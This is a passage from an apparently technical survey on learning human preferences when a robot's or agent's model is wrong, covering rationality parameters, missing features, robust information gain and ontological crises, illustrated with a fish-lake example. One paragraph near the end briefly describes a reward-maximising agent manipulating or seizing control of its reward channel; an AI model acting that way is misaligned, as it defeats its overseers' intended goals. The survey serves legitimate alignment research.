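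A fitted β also can't fully correct errors that always go in the same direction. Fitting β helped with simulated people who were short-sighted or cared too much about the most intense moment, but the system often still did much worse than one given the correct bias. It didn't help at all with people who were too optimistic about what would happen. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person who heads for a small reward because a larger one is too far away to consider. A system that assumes ordinary random errors infers that the two rewards are nearly equal. In that paper's simulations, assuming the wrong type of irrationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself.

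### A missing feature

A low β can also indicate that a feature is missing. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot infer β together with the weights:

1. Fix the length of the weight vector at 1, so that larger weights can't stand in for a larger β.
2. Assign a probability to every combination of weights and β.
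3. Update these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each demonstration.
4. Raise a flag if the most probable β is below a threshold for every set of weights.

The robot can then stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the person's input. It ignores the input automatically when β is close to zero, because every trajectory is about equally likely under any weights, so the input barely changes the posterior over the weights.

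In the vase example, with 12 answers for A and 8 for B, the best-fitting β is 0.18 under the "people first" hypothesis and 0 under "laptop first". With these values, the odds in favour of "people first" are 1.5 to 1 instead of 6,561 to 1. The low β values indicate that neither hypothesis explains the answers well, but the system's model still leaves out the vase.

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop.

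| What people were teaching | Did the robot have the feature? | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with a high β, for 10 of the 12 people |
| Keep away from the person's body | No | A low β for all weights |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | In some cases, a high β for avoiding the laptop |
| Stay close to the table | Yes | Often unclear from one demonstration, but correct from all 12 |

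The third case shows the method's main weakness. Some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, so the robot found an explanation that fit well but was wrong. In the fourth case, people lowered the cup gradually, but the formula favoured lowering it to the table at once, so good demonstrations looked careless.

The same idea works when a person pushes the arm to correct its motion. The robot compares the push u with u\*, the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

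β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight on the person's effort. For example, someone who twists the cup upright may also lower it slightly. Twisting is an inefficient way to lower a cup, so β̂ is small and the robot learns little about height.

In another study, 12 people corrected a robot that started with the wrong weights. When the corrections were about a feature the robot lacked, its behaviour was significantly closer to what people had been asked to teach if it estimated β than if it used a fixed β (p = 0.001). When the robot already had the feature, there was no significant difference. Participants reported less unintended learning, but they didn't find that the robot completed the task better. This makes sense, because ignoring a correction keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it what the person wanted.

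Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mistake a missing feature for slight noise. This becomes more likely as the robot considers more reward functions, because one of them may fit a few inputs by chance. They didn't test comparison queries. A comparison provides much less information than a demonstration, so a system would probably need many answers before it could detect a missing feature.

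Later work lets the person teach the feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and Tomlin, 2020), a robot that can't explain a correction asks the person to guide it from states where the missing feature is strong to states where it is weak. For the vase, the person would start with the cup beside it and move the cup away. The robot learns a function whose value falls along these paths, then adds it to the reward. This took less data and generalised better than learning a whole new reward from demonstrations. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method so that a person can teach each feature separately before teaching how to combine them. Both approaches depend on the person recognising which feature is missing and being able to show it in motion. (A feature may also be missing because the system's world model has changed, which the next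 section covers.)

### A person who attends to only some features

The system may have every relevant feature while the person overlooks some features or options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who can't judge a cheaper product on its merits and buys one in flashy packaging instead. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both fairly will learn that the shopper values flashy packaging. At worst, such a mistake pushes the robot towards the opposite of the true reward.

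Demonstrations are prone to this problem because people can't attend to everything at once. Suppose a user guides the coffee cup carefully around the laptop but forgets about the person sitting nearby. The system may infer that distance to the person doesn't matter. Questions about other features then have higher expected information gain, because the importance of that distance seems settled.

Merker and colleagues correct the posterior before asking any comparison questions. They divide the features into three groups:

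- **Well taught.** The demonstrations reliably show how the user wants the robot to handle the feature.
- **Poorly taught.** The feature matters to the task, but the demonstrations neglect it.
- **Irrelevant.** The feature has no bearing on the task, such as distance to the apple.

The method for finding poorly taught features comes from an earlier paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026). The method uses statistical variation in the demonstrations, and the robot then asks for new demonstrations of those features. To find irrelevant features, the researchers ask a language model about each one ten times and take the majority vote.

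They then fit a Gaussian to the posterior from the demonstrations and adjust it for each group of features. For well-taught features, they keep the estimated weights and their uncertainty. For poorly taught features, they make the prior flat, so only the answers to later questions determine those weights. For irrelevant features, they centre the weights on zero and use a narrower distribution when the language model's votes agree more.

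The method still chooses questions by expected information gain, which is now higher for questions about the poorly taught features because most of the uncertainty is in them. Merker and colleagues also tried keeping the original posterior and choosing questions only for their information about the poorly taught weights. This approach learned more slowly than editing the prior, which suggests that a more targeted criterion can't make up for a misleading posterior.

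When the robot adds a sentence asking the person to focus on a poorly taught feature, the choice model needs a separate β for each feature:

P(A) = exp(Σ βᵢwᵢφᵢ(A)) / [exp(Σ βᵢwᵢφᵢ(A)) + exp(Σ βᵢwᵢφᵢ(B))]

The system sets βᵢ to zero for every feature it doesn't mention, because it assumes the person will ignore those features. Therefore, if the two trajectories are equal on the mentioned features, the question has no information gain.

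#### Results in simulation

Merker and colleagues tested the method in the coffee scene and a similar scene with a stove. In each of the 20 cases, one or two features were poorly taught. They scored the method by the true reward of the trajectories that the learned reward function ranked highest.

On average, the edited prior outperformed the standard one by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less, which means that much of the gain came from discarding misleading evidence about the poorly taught features.

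Mistakes in sorting the features reduced the benefit. If the system labelled a well-taught feature as poorly taught, it discarded useful evidence, began with a worse reward function, and needed more answers to replace that evidence.

Explanations helped less consistently. They made little difference with the edited prior and two poorly taught features. With only one such feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. With the standard prior, asking with explanations eventually led to worse results than asking without them.

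The decline occurs because explained questions don't show how to balance the neglected feature against the others. In the coffee example, if users consider only distance to the person, a people-first user picks A 96% of the time and a laptop-first user picks it 73%, so the trade-off question is worth 0.08 bits instead of 0.53. As the system becomes surer of the neglected feature, that feature's weight also grows, and the cap on the length of w forces the other weights to shrink. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as features become clearer, but haven't tested this.

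#### Results with people

Twelve people used the coffee simulation with each combination of prior and explanation. The demonstrations had neglected the laptop in one task and the person in the other. The workload scale runs from 0 to 100, and a rank of 1 is best.

| Prior | Explanation | Average workload | Average preference rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Edited | No | 25.1 | 3.00 |
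| Standard | Yes | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Edited | Yes | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The edited prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both). Each helped by a similar amount alone, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002). Explanations also made the questions easier (p = 0.002), made their purpose clearer (p = 0.026) and reduced workload (p = 0.002). But participants didn't rank the four versions significantly differently. One participant liked balancing the features themselves, and another was unsure how much priority to give the feature the robot mentioned.

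The study gave the system the correct partition of the features, so it doesn't show whether the method would work if the system had to find neglected features itself. The demonstrations also came from a simulated person who completely ignored one feature. A real person may neglect a feature only some of the time, which would make that feature harder to classify.

Explanations may have helped these participants more than the simulated users because the simulated users already paid equal attention to every feature. The session may also have ended before the decline seen in simulation began.

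### When random questions do better

When the model is wrong, questions chosen by expected information gain can be worse than random ones. Suppose the true value of a feature x between 0 and 1 is x², but the system assumes that value is a linear function of x. Measurements at the two ends determine a line most precisely, so a system that maximises information gain takes all its measurements there and learns that the value is x. The mean squared error of this line over the whole range is six times that of a line fitted to evenly spread measurements.

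*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) reports the same effect in simulated preference learning. The system asked simulated people whether they would accept various gambles, and assumed that they maximised expected utility. When they did, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them at random. When they instead followed prospect theory, which describes real choices under risk better, information gain led to consistently worse predictions. The problem was generally greater when the misspecification was more severe.

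The damage was smaller when the system assumed noisier answers, which is similar to Ghosal and colleagues' recommendation to lower β. In simulations with straight lines and curves, almost all of the improvement came from less confident predictions rather than different questions. However, the system learns less from each answer, so it needs more of them. Sloman and colleagues also suggest mixing in exploratory questions or using more flexible models, though the results of these models are often harder to interpret.

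### Robust versions of information gain

Research on robust Bayesian inference goes back decades, but *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that much less work covers robust ways to choose experiments. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022) ranks experiments by their information gain under the worst small change to the prior. This guards against a slightly wrong prior but not against a wrong model of how the person chooses.

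Abdulsamad and colleagues allow for errors in both. They imagine an opponent who changes the joint distribution of parameters and answers to make the experiment as uninformative as possible, but can move it only a limited distance from the assumed model. The best response is to update beliefs more cautiously:

P(w | a) ∝ P(w) · P(a | w)^α

where α is between 0 and 1, and α = 1 gives the usual Bayes' rule. The system also scores questions by a more cautious version of information gain. With α = 0.5, the first answer in the coffee example raises the probability of people first from 0.5 to 0.75 instead of 0.9. The trade-off question scores 0.32 bits instead of 0.53.

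In a simulated comparison of two treatments, setting α to 0.115 reduced the average error to 0.071, from 0.106 with the standard method. In a regression problem with more extreme measurements than the model predicted, the best α reduced the error only from 0.257 to 0.247. Ordinary posteriors were overconfident in both problems, and lowering α brought the posteriors' confidence closer to how often they were right.

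This caution has drawbacks. The designer has to choose α before seeing any data, based on how much they trust the model. If α is too low, the system may choose overly conservative experiments, and as α approaches zero, so does every question's score. Like ordinary information gain, the robust score is biased when the system estimates it from samples. Abdulsamad and colleagues reduce the resulting errors by choosing experiments at random from an optimised distribution, which adds computation.

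*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the usual likelihood with a loss function that is less sensitive to a wrong model. This method can match the standard one when the model is correct and tends to do better when it isn't, but the designer has to choose a suitable loss function.

Cautious updates can't add a missing feature. In the vase example, setting α = 0.5 reduces the odds after 20 answers from 6,561:1 to 81:1, but the system still strongly favours a false hypothesis. It would need a question designed to reveal that its model is incomplete.

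*Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Catanach and Das, 2023) proposes a criterion that measures how well an experiment could detect an error in the model. It also proposes a version of information gain that accounts for such errors. Abdulsamad and colleagues point out that calculating this version requires a class of models that includes the true process. In the vase example, the designer would therefore have to include the possibility that the user cares about other objects on the table. Catanach and Das demonstrated their framework on a mechanical system and a model of an F-16 aircraft, not on preference questions.

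## Why does the criterion fail when the agent's world model changes?

In the vase example, the designer left something out from the start. An agent can also begin with suitable features and lose them later, when it learns a better world model with a different ontology, meaning the kinds of things and properties that the model distinguishes. If the reward function refers to the old ontology, the agent may be unable to apply it to the states that the new model predicts.

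*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. It describes an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, which may not refer to atoms, so it can no longer tell how well a state meets the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes such crises as cases where objects that people value turn out not to be part of "better" models.

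### De Blanc's mapping between models

De Blanc works with finite state models, whose states are hidden from the agent. Each time the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the previous state and the action. The new state determines the probability of each sensor reading. A model therefore consists of a matrix of transition probabilities Tˣ for each action x and one matrix A of sensor probabilities. The available actions and sensor readings stay the same when the model changes.

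The old utility function U scores each state of the old model. De Blanc looks for a function φ that maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The score of a new state is the average of U over that distribution, written U∘φ.

He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone has labelled the states. If the models are nearly identical in structure, φ should be nearly a one-to-one match. To find it, he adds a second function, φ⁻¹, which translates old states into new ones and need not be an exact inverse. Each model should then be able to simulate the other:

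1. Translate a state of the new model into the old model with φ.
2. Use the old model to predict the result of an action.
3. Translate the result back with φ⁻¹.
4. Compare it with the new model's own prediction.

In symbols, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ, where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The same should hold in the other direction, and matching states should lead to similar sensor readings. De Blanc measures each mismatch with a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, then searches for the pair of functions with the smallest total mismatch.

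He tested this on one example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares and can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best φ from ten runs of the search. The last column is not from the paper. It applies the same φ to a different goal, standing on the old square 3.

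| New square | Matching old square | New score, goal at the right end | New score, goal on old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent still walks to the right end, as most people would expect. This case is easy because the agent can sense the right end directly in both models. A goal of reaching old square 3 is harder to translate, because that square was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. In the longer corridor, square 4 is one step from the right end and square 3 is two steps from the left end. The mapping gives square 4 full utility and square 3 half, so the agent goes to square 4. But the lower utility of square 3 comes from uncertainty about which old square it matches, and U∘φ treats that utility as if it were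 known.

Translating an old square to the other model and back returns the same square at least 85% of the time, which fits de Blanc's observation that the round trip nearly recovers the original information. For the middle square of the new corridor, the figure is only 28%, because the old model had no separate state for it.

He calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He leaves the temperature example as an open question.

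### Splitting, merging and replacing categories

The 2016 thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* argues that people have treated a wide range of problems as one, although the problems differ in difficulty and need different methods. One large group concerns how finely a model divides things. For a learned reward function, it matters whether the new model splits an old category, merges several categories, or replaces them.

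When a model splits a category, the old reward function still seems to work. An agent that has learned to value fish can go on counting fish after it learns to tell two kinds apart, so it is easy to miss that the person might value the two kinds differently.

When the new model merges two categories, the agent has more information than it can use. Suppose the old model treated silver fish and dark fish as two species, with weights of 3 and 1, and the new model treats them as one species that changes colour during the year. If a fish is silver for half the year, averaging gives it a weight of 2. But the person may have cared about the colour. If so, the agent should keep colour as a feature, even if the new model no longer separates the fish by species.

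Replacing the world model can leave the agent with no goal. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines programmers who train a system to produce diamond. They label outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The system then develops a nuclear model of physics whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. If the system can't find any carbon atoms in this model, it gives every outcome the same score.

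The system might then act on a theory that it has almost abandoned. Suppose it gives the nuclear model a probability of 99.9% and the old atomic model 0.1%. All plans score zero under the nuclear model, so their ranking depends entirely on their scores under the atomic model. The system would choose the same plan as if it were certain that the atomic model was true.

Soares wants a system that could work out that nuclei with six protons are the carbon atoms. He suggests that the methods it uses to infer a world model from its sensors might also identify what the programmers had labelled. When the model improved, the system could return to the training data and reattach the labels to the right objects. He considers this promising but far from usable, partly because people describe goals at a higher level than atoms and researchers need to better understand models with several levels.

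Even the six-proton rule is ambiguous, because carbon nuclei can have different numbers of neutrons and the training labels do not show whether the programmers would count them all equally. They probably would, but the system has to learn that from another source.

### One fish count becomes two

In a hypothetical example, an agent manages a lake for its owner and has learned what she wants by asking her to compare plans. Its world model had one relevant feature, the number of fish f, in hundreds. Her answers showed that she preferred more fish, and the agent learned the reward function R = wf with w = 1.

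The agent's new model separates native fish, n, from stocked fish, s, which come from a hatchery. The old count was the total, n + s. The reward function now needs two weights:

R = w₁n + w₂s

In all the plans that the owner compared, the lake had equal numbers of the two kinds, so n and s were each f/2. For those plans, the new formula becomes

R = (w₁ + w₂) · f/2

This matches the old reward function if w₁ + w₂ = 2. The difference w₁ − w₂ does not appear, so her answers give no information about it. The table shows the probability that each of four owners would choose the first plan in two questions, using the standard choice model with β = 1.

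| What the owner wants | w₁ | w₂ | 300 of each kind, or 200 of each | 300 native and 200 stocked, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fish equally | 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| Only native fish | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| Only stocked fish | 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Native fish, and as few stocked fish as possible | 3 | −1 | 88% | 98% |

Another thousand questions like the first would not help, because all four owners answer them with the same probabilities.

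Lang and Forré (2025) prove a general version of this in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They assume access to the exact ratings that people give an AI system's behaviour, based on what they believe it has done. Each trajectory is described by a list of feature strengths, and its reward is a weighted sum of those strengths. If the weights could initially take any values, the ratings determine the reward of every trajectory if and only if each list that can occur is a weighted sum of lists that the person has judged.

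In the lake example, the judged lists are pairs such as (3, 3) and (2, 2). Adding or scaling them always gives two equal numbers, so they can never produce (3, 2). Even exact ratings of the judged behaviours can't rule out a change to the weights that adds zero to each of them, which here means raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount. Comparisons give less information than exact ratings, so they can't rule it out either.

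### Copying the old weight

A goal translation is a rule that restates a goal from the old ontology in terms of the new one. The simplest translation for the lake gives both kinds of fish the old weight, so R = w(n + s). De Blanc's method gives the same formula if φ matches each new state with the old state with the same total number of fish.

Now suppose the agent considers asking for a preference between a plan with 300 native and 200 stocked fish and a plan with 200 native and 300 stocked fish. Both plans have 500 fish, so their rewards are equal whatever w is. Each answer therefore has a probability of 50% under every hypothesis, and the question's expected information gain is zero.

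If the totals differ, the answer may help the agent estimate w, but it can't reveal anything about w₁ − w₂. An answer can't give more information about a quantity than that quantity's entropy, and the entropy of w₁ − w₂ is zero because the agent is certain that the difference is zero. So no question about the difference can score above zero bits, no matter how large the pool of questions is or how much the owner cares about the difference.

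The agent may also misread the answers it gets. Suppose the owner cares only about native fish and chooses between a plan with 300 native and 100 stocked fish and a plan with 200 native and 400 stocked fish. She chooses the first plan 88% of the time. With the copied weight, the agent expects her to choose it 12% of the time, because the first plan has fewer fish in total. When she chooses it, the agent will treat her choice as a mistake or as evidence that w is lower than it thought. Misspecification causes the same kind of error in a fixed model.

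Lang and Forré's theorem allows prior limits on which rewards are possible, and such limits can remove the remaining ambiguity. Copying the weight assumes one such limit, w₁ = w₂. If the designer allows only rewards that meet it, the old ratings fully determine the reward. But this helps only if the true reward function meets the limit, which the agent still needs to find out.

A Bayesian update that allows unequal weights gives a different result from copying. Suppose w₁ and w₂ have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1, and the old answers fix their sum at 2. Each weight then has a mean of 1, the same as the copied weight, but a standard deviation of 0.71. Copying ignores the roughly 16% probability that one of the weights is negative, which would mean that the owner wants fewer fish of that kind.

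### When the old concept survives

One response is to look for a more reliable way to carry concepts from one model to another. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which this is guaranteed to work. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but doesn't observe directly, such as the number of fish in a lake. Suppose that there are two surveys of the lake, one in spring and one in autumn. The old fish count is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

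- Once the count is known, one survey gives no further information about the other.
- Either survey is enough on its own to work out the count.

The new model must make the same predictions as the old one about the two surveys, though the models may disagree about other observations. The new model's latents must also fully explain the connection between the surveys. Wentworth and Lorell prove that these latents then determine the old count. Information can pass between the surveys only through the new latents, and both surveys contain the count, so the latents must contain it too.

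The paper also shows that no weaker conditions would give this guarantee. The new model could use either the spring survey or the autumn survey as its latent, so the count has to be recoverable from each survey alone.

The result also holds approximately. In a worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then flips the same coin another 1,000 times. The old concept is which side came up more often. The two batches nearly always agree on this, and the theorem shows that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it.

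For the lake, this guarantees that the agent can recover the old count from its new model, as n + s. But all four owners in the table would agree on the number of fish and disagree about whether that number is what matters. A theorem about concepts that explain observations can't settle that disagreement. The owner may have wanted fish, or something that always increased with the number of fish in the plans she saw.

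### What happens to each part of the calculation

To calculate expected information gain, the agent needs a set of hypotheses, a prior over them, a choice model and a set of candidate questions. A change in the world model affects all four.

Each old hypothesis is a weight on the total number of fish. If the agent keeps calculating the total, it can still use these hypotheses, but they all treat the two kinds of fish alike. If it stops calculating the total and has no replacement for it, every plan gets the same reward, as in the diamond example. The choice model then gives every answer a probability of 50% under every hypothesis, so every question scores zero.

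Suppose the designer adds hypotheses with unequal weights. The old posterior gives a distribution for w₁ + w₂ but not for w₁ − w₂, so the designer has to choose a distribution for the difference. The table shows how this choice affects the score of the question comparing 300 native and 200 stocked fish with 200 native and 300 stocked fish.

| Prior for w₁ − w₂ | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|
| Certainly 0 | 0 |
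| 0.2 or −0.2, equally likely | 0.007 |
| 2.2 or −2.2, equally likely | 0.53 |

The old answers fit all three priors equally well, so the score depends on what the designer assumed about a distinction the owner has never had a chance to comment on.

A wide prior on every new distinction creates a different problem. A better model of the lake might also separate fish by age, depth and parasite load, and the old data could leave it unclear whether each of these differences affects the reward. A question about depth would then have as much expected information gain as one about native fish. Soares describes a system that asks about wind patterns for a week and elevation for another, and the programmers lose interest long before it asks whether happy-looking people need to have brains. He argues that a safe system must be able to find plausibly relevant new dimensions that the training data doesn't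 cover and ask about them, but he regards finding them as an open problem.

The choice model assumes that the owner's reward function already covers the new distinction and that she can see the distinction in the plans. If the plans show only total numbers, she can't base her answers on the distinction. Even if they show both kinds, she may never have thought about where the fish come from.

Some researchers use the term model splintering for changes that leave an old concept or reward function without a clear meaning. *Beyond the human training distribution* suggests that such a change can take the agent outside the real and imagined situations about which people have even vague preferences. An owner with no opinion might choose at random, as someone who values both kinds equally would. After enough such answers, the agent would conclude that w₁ = w₂, even though the owner might form a strong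 preference once she learned more about stocked fish.

*Reward splintering for AI design* says there may be no single right answer in such cases. People can extend an old definition by looking for simplicity, consistency or an analogy with their other values. If several extensions still seem reasonable, the paper proposes a conservative mix of them. A choice model that assigns the owner one fixed w cannot represent this situation.

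The candidate questions can also be out of date. The agent's pool contains plans from the period when the numbers of the two kinds of fish were always equal. For any two of these plans, the difference in reward depends only on w₁ + w₂. So even with the right hypotheses and a wide prior, every question in the pool gives zero bits about w₁ − w₂. The agent needs new plans in which the numbers differ, such as stopping deliveries from the hatchery, and its new model has to predict their outcomes.

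If the agent uses the copied weight and already knows w well, its best question has an expected gain close to zero. Even a small penalty for the owner's time then makes the net value negative, and the stopping rule of Bıyık and colleagues ends the questions. Value of information also fails, because it averages over the same hypotheses, and under them no answer would change the plan. The agent may then switch to a cheaper plan that replaces the native fish with slightly more stocked ones.

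### Would a reward on raw observations avoid the problem?

One objection is that the problem comes from using named features. A neural network could instead learn the reward directly from camera images of the lake. The pixel format stays the same when the agent replaces its world model, so the learned function can still score any image without a translation.

The domain of the reward function stays the same. De Blanc makes a similar point about an agent's percepts, its sensor readings, which are a part of its ontology that doesn't change. But a function can be defined for every image and still be wrong about new ones. Hatcheries often mark stocked fish by clipping a fin, so a camera could in principle tell them from wild fish. One network might learn to count all fish, another only unclipped fish, and a third only clipped fish. After scaling, all three would give the same scores to the old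 images, in which the two kinds were equally common, but different scores to new images in which they no longer were.

Testing on held-out images from the old set wouldn't reveal the difference. Soares retells a well-known parable about a classifier trained to spot tanks hidden among trees. It did extremely well on photographs held out of training, but badly on new ones. The pictures with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny day, so the classifier had learned to recognise brightness.

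A reward on raw observations has one advantage over copying the weight. If the system trains several networks and they learn different rules, they will disagree about images with unequal numbers of native and stocked fish, so a question about such images would have a positive expected information gain. But counting everything that looks like a fish may be so much easier to learn that all five members of an ensemble do it, and then the question scores zero again. Differences among the networks come from their random starting weights and the training method, which have nothing to do with the owner's wishes.

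Comments on *Implications of automated ontology identification* raise the related question of where a system would get information about people's values if it could learn the right extension from a small, narrow dataset that doesn't contain them. In the lake example, a network that always learns the simplest rule will arrive at one extension, but the owner had no part in choosing it.

The observations may also not distinguish native fish from stocked ones. Suppose the agent has sonar instead of a camera, and the sonar gives only the total number of fish. The agent could infer from hatchery records how many are stocked, so its world model would contain both numbers. But a reward function on sonar readings would still have to give the same score to a lake full of native fish and a lake full of stocked ones, so no number of questions could teach the agent a preference between them.

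In another version of the objection, the agent has no learned reward and instead maximises a reward signal that someone sends it. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, works this way. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the signal is only a proxy for changes in the world, and the agent may manipulate the system that produces it. Soares expects a sufficiently intelligent system of this kind to behave as intended only until it can take control of its reward channel. A reward learned from camera images has a similar weakness, since plastic fish in front of the camera might score as well as live ones.

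## What would the agent need in order to ask what its goal now means?

The lake agent never asked about stocked fish because it had already settled how to restate its goal. The method of de Blanc has the same limitation, since it works out a translation from the structure of two world models and consults nobody. An agent could instead treat the goal translation as the unknown, and choose questions by how much they reveal about it. With t for the translation and a for the owner's answer, the formula is the same as for weights:

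I = H(a) − E[H(a | t)]

where E averages over the translations. (The lake and all the numbers about it below are invented for illustration.)

Suppose the agent considers two translations equally likely. "Count both" adds the two kinds of fish together, and "native only" ignores the stocked ones. The agent asks the owner to choose between a lake with 10 native fish and a lake with 5 native and 10 stocked fish. The mixed lake ranks higher under "count both" but lower under "native only". If the owner has a 90% chance of choosing the lake that ranks higher under her own goal, the question has an expected information gain of 0.531 bits. If the agent already gives one translation a 90% probability, the expected gain is 0.211 bits. An agent that had copied the old weight would score the same question at zero, or close to it.

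### When the true translation is missing

Now suppose the owner dislikes stocked fish, a possibility neither translation covers. The table shows the scores of four lakes under the two translations and her true goal. Each pair of weights adds up to 2, and the two kinds of fish were equally common in the old plans, so each old plan scores the same under all three goals.

| Lake | Count both (n + s) | Native only (2n) | Her true goal (3n − s) |
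|---|---|---|---|
| 10 native | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 5 native, 10 stocked | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 native, 20 stocked | 21 | 2 | −17 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She chooses the 10 native fish, as "native only" predicts. Three such answers multiply the odds by 9³, or 729, so the agent gives "native only" a probability of 99.9%. Asking a fourth time is expected to yield about 0.003 bits, so the agent would stop there if it gave her time almost any weight. It would then prefer a lake with 1 native and 20 stocked fish to an empty one, while the owner would much prefer the empty one.

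Her answers don't reveal the agent's error, because "native only" and her true goal predict the same choice equally reliably. The agent could discover the error by asking whether she prefers the lake with 20 stocked fish to an empty lake. But both of its translations predict that she does, and if they predict it equally strongly, the question's expected information gain is zero.

### Leaving room for an unlisted translation

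The agent could reserve some probability for a goal it hasn't thought of. In the next table, this extra hypothesis, "something else", starts at 10%, and the two translations split the rest evenly. "Something else" gives every answer a probability of 50%. The table shows what the agent believes after the same three answers and how it scores two possible next questions.

| Extra hypothesis | Its probability after three answers | Repeating the first question, in bits | Asking about 20 stocked fish or an empty lake, in bits |
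|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.003 | 0 |
| "Something else" | 4% | 0.028 | 0.025 |
| "Stocked fish count against" | 18% | 0.003 | 0.33 |

The vague hypothesis loses probability even though it is true, because "native only" predicted the answers better. It also gives the agent no reason to prefer the revealing question over a repeat of the old one. If the agent happens to ask about the 20 stocked fish and the owner refuses them three times, the probability of "something else" rises to 83%. Reserving probability this way can therefore warn the agent that its specific hypotheses may be wrong, but the agent needs a specific alternative to know what to ask about.

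*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) calls the general problem inductive ambiguity identification. A system should detect cases that its training data leave undetermined, and ask the user only about those. The closest existing method is KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) describes as a game. For each new case, the learner either predicts the answer or declares the case ambiguous and sees a label. It loses if any prediction is off by more than a set tolerance, so it predicts only when all the hypotheses that have done well so far roughly agree. Learners can win with high probability, while declaring few cases ambiguous, if the hypotheses form a small finite set or are weighted sums of a few features.

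The lake fits that description if the agent allows any pair of weights. All the pairs that match the old answers agree about lakes with equal numbers of the two kinds but disagree about the rest. A KWIK learner would therefore ask about the lake with 20 stocked fish, even if nobody had listed a dislike of stocked fish as a possibility. This is an advantage over information gain, which averages over a prior and can give an improbable disagreement almost no weight.

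The guarantee holds only if one of the hypotheses is correct. If the owner is worried about parasites that stocked fish carry, and the agent has no feature for parasites, no pair of weights is right. Taylor and colleagues mention a version of KWIK that tolerates some errors of this kind, but the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of features. If it doubled with each feature, 20 features would require about a million questions.

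MIRI's other proposal is to assume that the prior contains a "grain of truth". If P is the unknown correct prior and Q is the one the system uses, every hypothesis f has to satisfy

Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k

for some constant k. An agent that gives the true translation 10% meets this with k = 10. Its predictions of the owner's answers then lose at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, to those of the true translation, however many questions it asks. An agent that gives the true translation no probability can't meet the condition with any k. MIRI reported promising early results for a few kinds of learning problem, but no complete method.

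### Where the alternatives could come from

Some methods generate alternatives by training models to fit the same labels but differ elsewhere. *CoinRun* (2023) takes its name from a video game in which a coin always lies at the right end during training. Agents learn to run to the right, and they ignore the coin when it is placed elsewhere. The paper describes one method that penalises models for relying on the same features. Another method, DivDis, gives a single model several outputs and penalises them for sharing information on unlabelled data.

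For the lake, the unlabelled data would be plans with unequal numbers of the two kinds of fish, so one output might learn to count all fish and another only the native ones. This addresses the problem from the previous section, where every network in an ensemble could learn the same rule and the decisive question would score zero. But nothing in the training identifies which differences matter to the owner, so the outputs could also disagree about depth or water temperature.

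People can suggest alternatives too. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) asked crowd workers to find images for which the question "Is there a dog in this image?" has no clear answer. The workers found cases the researchers hadn't foreseen. For instance, the researchers had thought of a "toy dog" only as a children's toy. Such requests can also go wrong. In the pilots, some workers repeated the ambiguity in the example they were given, and others sent ambiguous images that had nothing to do with dogs.

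The lake agent could let its owner reply "neither, because…", which might bring up parasites or some other concern that no method would generate. The relevant difference can be one that hardly anyone would list as a possible meaning. In a case that Taylor and colleagues report from the laboratory of the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, a classifier seemed to recognise types of bug very accurately, but it was using the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides, which varied with the day each slide was made.

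### Keeping the old questions

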